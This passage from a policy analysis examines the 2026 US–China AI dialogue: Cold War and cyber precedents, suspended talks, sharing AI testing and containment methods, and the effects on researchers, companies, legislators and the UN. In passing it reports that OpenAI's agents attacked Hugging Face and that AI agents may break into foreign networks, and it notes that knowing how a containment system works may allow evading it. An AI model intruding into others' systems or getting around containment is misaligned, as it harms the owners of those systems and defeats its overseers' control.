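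The timing is also less favourable than in 1985, when the sentence accompanied negotiations that led to a treaty. The leaders repeated it in 2026 after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February, and with no negotiations to replace it. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, China rejects three-way limits because its arsenal is smaller, with more than 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Ozimek cites a Pentagon projection of 1,000 Chinese warheads by the end of the decade.

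Shane Croucher dismissed the nuclear sentence as a recycled vow in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) and pointed out that the declaration mentioned none of the wars then under way. Daryl Kimball of the Washington-based Arms Control Association told Reuters that repeating the vow was positive but that disarmament needed action. Kimball's view is more useful for judging the talks, because the sentence requires nothing of the three governments but could still help an official who wants a first meeting on nuclear risks.

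Great powers can also use a joint text to weaken a norm. The leaders stressed the immunity of state officials in the third point of the declaration and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told Reuters that this pushback against international norms and courts was the most interesting part. A US–China text on AI could have a similar effect if, for example, the two governments agreed that foreign regulators should leave their companies alone.

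### Suspending talks as a bargaining tool

Governments often break off talks to protest the other side's actions. China has done this to the United States in several fields.

In May 2014, China suspended a working group on cyber issues that had been set up only a year earlier. It did so the day after the US Justice Department announced charges against the five Chinese army officers. The working group never resumed in its old form, and new ministerial talks replaced it only in December 2015, after Obama and Xi had made their pledge. The two countries therefore had no regular official talks on cyber issues for about a year and a half, when they had the most to argue about.

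In August 2022, China responded to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cutting off military talks and suspending cooperation on climate change, drugs and other crime. It stopped discussing accidents between armed forces while its own exercises around Taiwan were making one more likely. Biden and Xi agreed to restart climate talks that November, but defence officials did not resume their policy talks until January 2024.

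In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had met once, in November 2023. The AI talks also lapsed in 2024, but without an announcement. The lapse may have been harder to reverse than the arms control suspension, because there was no suspension to lift.

Suspending talks is attractive to the side that values them less. American officials wanted military and nuclear talks to reduce the danger of war, while Chinese officials often doubted that these talks served China's interests. Beijing could therefore deny Washington something it wanted without giving up much. It could also get credit for restoring the talks later, as it did at Woodside in 2023, where the return of military contacts was one of the main results.

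It is less clear that suspending talks changes the conduct it is meant to punish. The United States kept the charges against the officers and continued to sell arms to Taiwan. Pelosi's successor as speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 rather than in Taipei, which may have been a concession to Beijing. But Taiwanese officials reportedly also preferred California, so the choice of location is weak evidence that suspending talks worked.

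The United States and Russia have also suspended talks and cooperation to make a political point. Washington halted strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and postponed Blinken's trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon. That same month, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, including its inspections, so even a binding treaty with verification can be interrupted this way.

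The annual meetings of the American and Soviet navies lasted better, probably because both navies benefited from them. If Chinese officials see the AI dialogue as a favour to Washington, it will be an obvious thing to suspend in the next dispute over Taiwan or chips. Reports that help Chinese companies and hospitals protect their systems would give Beijing more reason to continue.

### How much these cases can support

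| Case | What the governments agreed | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Specific rules for crews and a yearly review | Fewer dangerous encounters, though some continued | Better relations and a larger Soviet fleet |
| Climate, 2014 | A target for each country | Helped to produce the Paris Agreement; little clear effect on emissions | Smog, cheaper solar power and earlier UN decisions |
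| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | No state support for theft to benefit companies | Fewer detected intrusions, then US findings of renewed theft | Threatened sanctions, military reform and better concealment |
| Nuclear war, 1985 | A shared principle and more talks | Missile treaty two years later | Gorbachev's own aims and existing negotiations |
| Nuclear war, 2026 | The principle again and an undated dialogue | Nothing yet | Too early to judge |

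Most of these cases are famous because the governments agreed on something. Talks that ended after one unproductive meeting are much harder to find, so the table can't show how often dialogue succeeds. The Soviet cases also involved two armed forces of roughly equal strength dealing with weapons they already had. AI is changing faster than those weapons did, and private companies build most of the systems.

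Classifying a past promise as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma requires similar caution. An analyst has to establish what each side wanted before looking at what it did. Otherwise, it is easy to call a promise an assurance game because it held, or a prisoner's dilemma because it failed. For the 1972 agreement, the collisions of the 1960s are some independent evidence that both navies had reason to protect their ships and crews.

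The cases show that rivals can change their conduct after an unenforced agreement, and that some of these agreements last through a bad period in relations. A promise can also be kept for a while and then broken. The most useful comparison is between the American–Soviet rules at sea and the later American–Chinese ones, which were similar but seem to have had quite different results. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain success, although two examples cannot establish what does.

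The agreement on ships has the clearest record. This may be because specific promises about visible conduct work best, or because ships are easy to watch. A vague promise about hidden conduct might have changed behavior just as much without leaving evidence that anyone could find.

Officials or independent researchers could avoid part of this problem for AI by collecting data before the incident channel opens. FireEye's figures from 2013 and 2014 make it possible to see that Chinese intrusions were already falling when Obama and Xi made their pledge. For AI, researchers or officials could record each month how often agents run from one country entered computers in the other without permission. Without data from before the channel opened, both governments could credit it with an improvement that had already begun without it.

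## What an official dialogue changes for people who work on AI governance

The AI dialogue's main effect on people who work on AI governance is that officials in Washington and Beijing now have a reason to ask them for their tests, drafts and incident reports. It gives nobody outside the two governments a new right or duty. Much of the effect is still to come, since there is no public record of an AI session after September.

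### Researchers and government testing bodies

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices, which would make contact between American and Chinese testers part of official policy. CAISI has the most relevant experience on the American side. In May it announced agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But an executive order Trump signed on 2 June puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a separate scheme, in which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. CAISI's parent agency has only a consultative role in that scheme. Bessent's Treasury could therefore promise Beijing an exchange that depends on CAISI's staff,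 who work for another department.

Several institutes test models in China, which has no single equivalent of CAISI. One of them, the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an initiative in July asking organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources.

A method for testing a model can also improve it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give an example. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to draw out its best performance. Telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some models now receive that instruction by default. Sharing a newer technique of this kind might make the other country's models more capable.

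Bucknall and colleagues examined joint safety research for four risks: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged that it would be easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim someone has already made, and a company can prove how much computing power it used to train a model without revealing how to train a better one.

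The dangers in this table largely follow their analysis, and the last column suggests what officials could do about each.

| What the two sides could exchange | Main danger | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an incident and report forms | Either side may favour wording that suits its own companies | Start here |
| Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's equipment and security | Develop the method openly and negotiate inspections later |
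| Software for running tests | A partner may hide a backdoor in it | Use open-source tools that anyone can check |
| Tests for false or biased answers | Little technical danger, but the governments disagree about which answers are false | Exchange tests on uncontroversial facts |
| Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge | The questions may reveal secrets or give developers a target | Share the procedure but not the questions |
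| Ways to draw out a model's best performance | They may improve the other side's models | Keep the newest ones at home |

Unfortunately, both governments are especially interested in hacking, where an exchange is risky. In a July paper to the UN, China proposed a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). Testers could still make progress without showing each other their hacking tasks, by agreeing on how many attempts a model gets at each task, whether they switch off its safety filters first, and what score counts as high risk.

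Sharing a safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices (typically coded locks) that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive information about weapons.

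A better lock also didn't make a warhead more destructive, but many AI safety methods make models more capable. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which has made the models both safer and more useful. The closest AI equivalents to the nuclear lock are systems that watch and contain a model from outside, such as one that cuts an agent's network access if the agent leaves its test environment. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly evaluating such systems is less risky than jointly evaluating models. But someone who knows exactly how a containment system works may find a way around it, so the two sides should exchange general designs and keep their own systems' settings secret.

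The paper is more useful for deciding where to start cooperating than whether to cooperate, because the researchers did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. They also described the Lima statement as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond what Biden and Xi published.

An official dialogue changes less for university researchers. Chinese scientists have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, even in years when the two governments barely discussed the subject. Researchers still have to check export controls and sanctions lists before working together, because the dialogue doesn't exempt anyone from them.

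### Organisers of unofficial talks

While the official talks were suspended or had lapsed, unofficial meetings were among the few places where Americans and Chinese could discuss AI risks at length, so organisers could reasonably count a frank conversation as a success. Now that officials have their own agenda, they have more use for drafts from these meetings.

A communiqué that urges "cooperation on incident reporting" no longer helps much, because the two governments have already agreed to that in principle. They still lack a text that settles the details. A group of engineers from both countries could write a two-page version in English and Chinese, test it on six past incidents and mark the sentences they could not agree on. Negotiators could also use the marked sentences to see where to expect trouble.

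Until the governments name leads for the AI dialogue, the best places to send such a draft are probably the offices of Bessent and He Lifeng.

Experts in unofficial talks may speak less freely once their government has a position, because those who depend on it for funding or access have more reason to repeat that position. This pressure is probably stronger in China. Organisers who concentrate on helping officials could also drop subjects that officials avoid. For example, the September texts do not mention verification, which Western and Chinese scientists discussed as an area for joint research at their 2024 meeting in Venice. Reserving part of each unofficial meeting for such subjects would be sensible, especially as a government may suspend the official talks again.

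### AI companies

Because of the incident channel, an American developer that reports a failure to its own government now has to consider that officials may pass part of the report to Beijing, and a Chinese developer has the same worry about Washington. Companies will be more willing to report failures if they know in advance which details their government would share.

American companies also have a newer reason to be cautious about what they tell officials. During the summer, the Trump administration restricted the release of several frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that tells officials about a dangerous capability may therefore lose weeks of sales. The dialogue doesn't remove that risk, and could increase it if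 officials start asking what they should tell China before a release.

Many people inside these companies want governments to do more. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

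The letter warns that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an unpredictable amount. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it does not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argues that no single company or country can slow down alone.

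The support came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which helps explain it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards said that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories' employers still gain by moving first, and some of them want a tougher line on foreign competitors. Willison pointed out that Anthropic had recently called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Chinese officials may suspect that an American proposal to pace AI is meant to preserve an American lead.

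The AI dialogue does not yet do what the letter asks, because exchanging views produces no tools. Joint research on ways to prove how much computing power each side uses would come closest, since companies are unlikely to slow down without evidence that their rivals have too. Washington could pay for that research without agreeing to a slowdown. But the letter is addressed only to the US government, and the effort it describes would also need support from Chinese companies and officials.

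### Legislators

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that it would let China take the lead. That is a good reason to reject a rule only if the rule slows American developers, Chinese developers face nothing comparable, and the lost time matters more than the harm the rule prevents. The AI dialogue is mainly relevant to whether Chinese developers face comparable rules, and it is weak evidence even on that because neither government has promised to make its companies do anything.

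Chinese law is a better guide. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules are partly about political censorship, so they are not equivalent to testing a model for hacking or weapons knowledge. But a legislator can cite them to show that Chinese developers are regulated, and that would still be true if the talks collapsed.

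The administration also weakened the argument by holding up American models for several weeks on security grounds. Officials can hardly claim now that every delay would be disastrous. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI. The same confidence could help the case for a modest testing law, but it could disappear if a Chinese model came out ahead, so legislators should not rely on it for long.

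The talks may also make legislation harder to pass. Officials could ask Congress to wait, arguing that a new law would give away something they could trade for a Chinese commitment. That argument could be reasonable for a limit on training, but it is a poor reason to delay incident reporting, which the channel depends on. Congress could instead pass a costly rule that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted a similar one, although this would let Beijing decide when American companies had to comply.

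Congress can find out more about the talks than the public can. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center in Washington, said Congress can complicate China policy through hearings, investigations and oversight (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Since 2023, American law has required the executive to send Congress important non-binding texts it concludes with foreign governments. A legislator could start by asking who leads the AI dialogue and whether the November session took place.

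### Other states and the United Nations

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the first forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate and a seat for all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' summary gives figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance above 4,200.

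The meeting produced that summary but no agreement. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw convergence in four areas. These included the views that AI could do a great deal for development if countries build the capacity to use it, and that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates agreed less about human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but a joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! also found very little in the statements about where governments could deal with AI risks to peace and security.

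The American and Chinese positions are far apart. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi in February that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. When the UN launched its dialogue in September 2025, the United States was the only country to push back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The United States attended the dialogue in Geneva only at working level, and its delegate spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

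China's ambassador, Jia Guide, told the Geneva meeting that the UN should be the main channel and that countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). After the September summit, China's foreign ministry also called the talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed. In a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the organization was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

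There is good reason to fear that the AI dialogue will displace wider talks. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If the two agree on what counts as a serious incident, other countries may have to accept their definition. Those countries could also go unwarned, since nothing in the September texts would require either government to tell Australia, for example, if another AI agent broke into its systems.

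The AI dialogue could also help the UN process. Participants at the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries make their rules minimally compatible by 2027, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) listed possible elements, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and linked incident reporting. A published US–China incident form would give countries a text to adopt or improve.

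Neither effect is visible yet. The next UN session is due in New York in May 2027, and the current mandate provides for none after that. If Washington and Beijing publish their definitions before then, other governments can discuss them there. If they keep the definitions private, other countries will have to write their own, which may be incompatible. Given what Kratsios has said, American officials are unlikely to take a bilateral text to the UN, but Chinese officials might.

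Other governments can act in the meantime. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said countries did not have to wait for a structure that all 193 members agree on (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to bring middle powers together, partly because it has channels to both Washington and Beijing. Such a group could ask the US and Chinese governments to promise to warn any country whose systems an AI agent enters.

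### Objections to holding the dialogue at all

Some critics think that a government can use talks to buy time, appearing responsible while its companies race ahead. The earlier official talks did little to disprove this, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called their results modest. But buying time only works if the other side holds back in the meantime, and Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November despite the talks. The objection would be stronger if American officials were postponing such measures to protect the dialogue. Media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before Shenzhen suggest that this may have happened to some extent.

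The dialogue is unlikely to slow AI development, because neither government wants that. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and China's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 90% of the economy by 2030. In its July paper to the UN, China also insists that each country may choose its own path of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with a shared limit on its pace. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even so, both governments have an interest in hearing about each other's AI accidents.

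Work by Bucknall and colleagues suggests that the risk of leaks is real but varies with the type of information. Officials can keep dangerous test questions and model details out of an exchange, but their concerns are harder to hide, because even asking how the other side tests for a particular weapon reveals an interest in that weapon. Agreeing on the questions in writing beforehand would reduce this risk but make the conversation stiffer.

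Talks could also become a substitute for rules at home. A minister under pressure to regulate can point to the dialogue and say the government is already dealing with the problem. In principle, the incident channel should have the opposite effect, since it needs domestic reporting to work. But the United States has passed no federal reporting law since September, and Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws. If officials in either country cite the dialogue as a reason not to legislate, the critics will have a good case.

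The most serious objection to an agreement is that it would bind only the more transparent side. Suppose both governments promise that their companies will test models for hacking ability before release. If an American company skipped the tests, an employee, a journalist or a congressional committee might well expose it. A Chinese company would face less scrutiny, so the United States could end up complying with the agreement while China violated it.

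How easily each country can check what the other is doing depends on the subject. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so American researchers can test them, while Chinese researchers cannot do the same with closed American models. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victims may notice even if its makers say nothing. A limit on training would be the hardest to check, because it happens in data centres that the other side cannot enter. The two governments should therefore have a reliable way to measure each other's computing power before either accepts such a limit.
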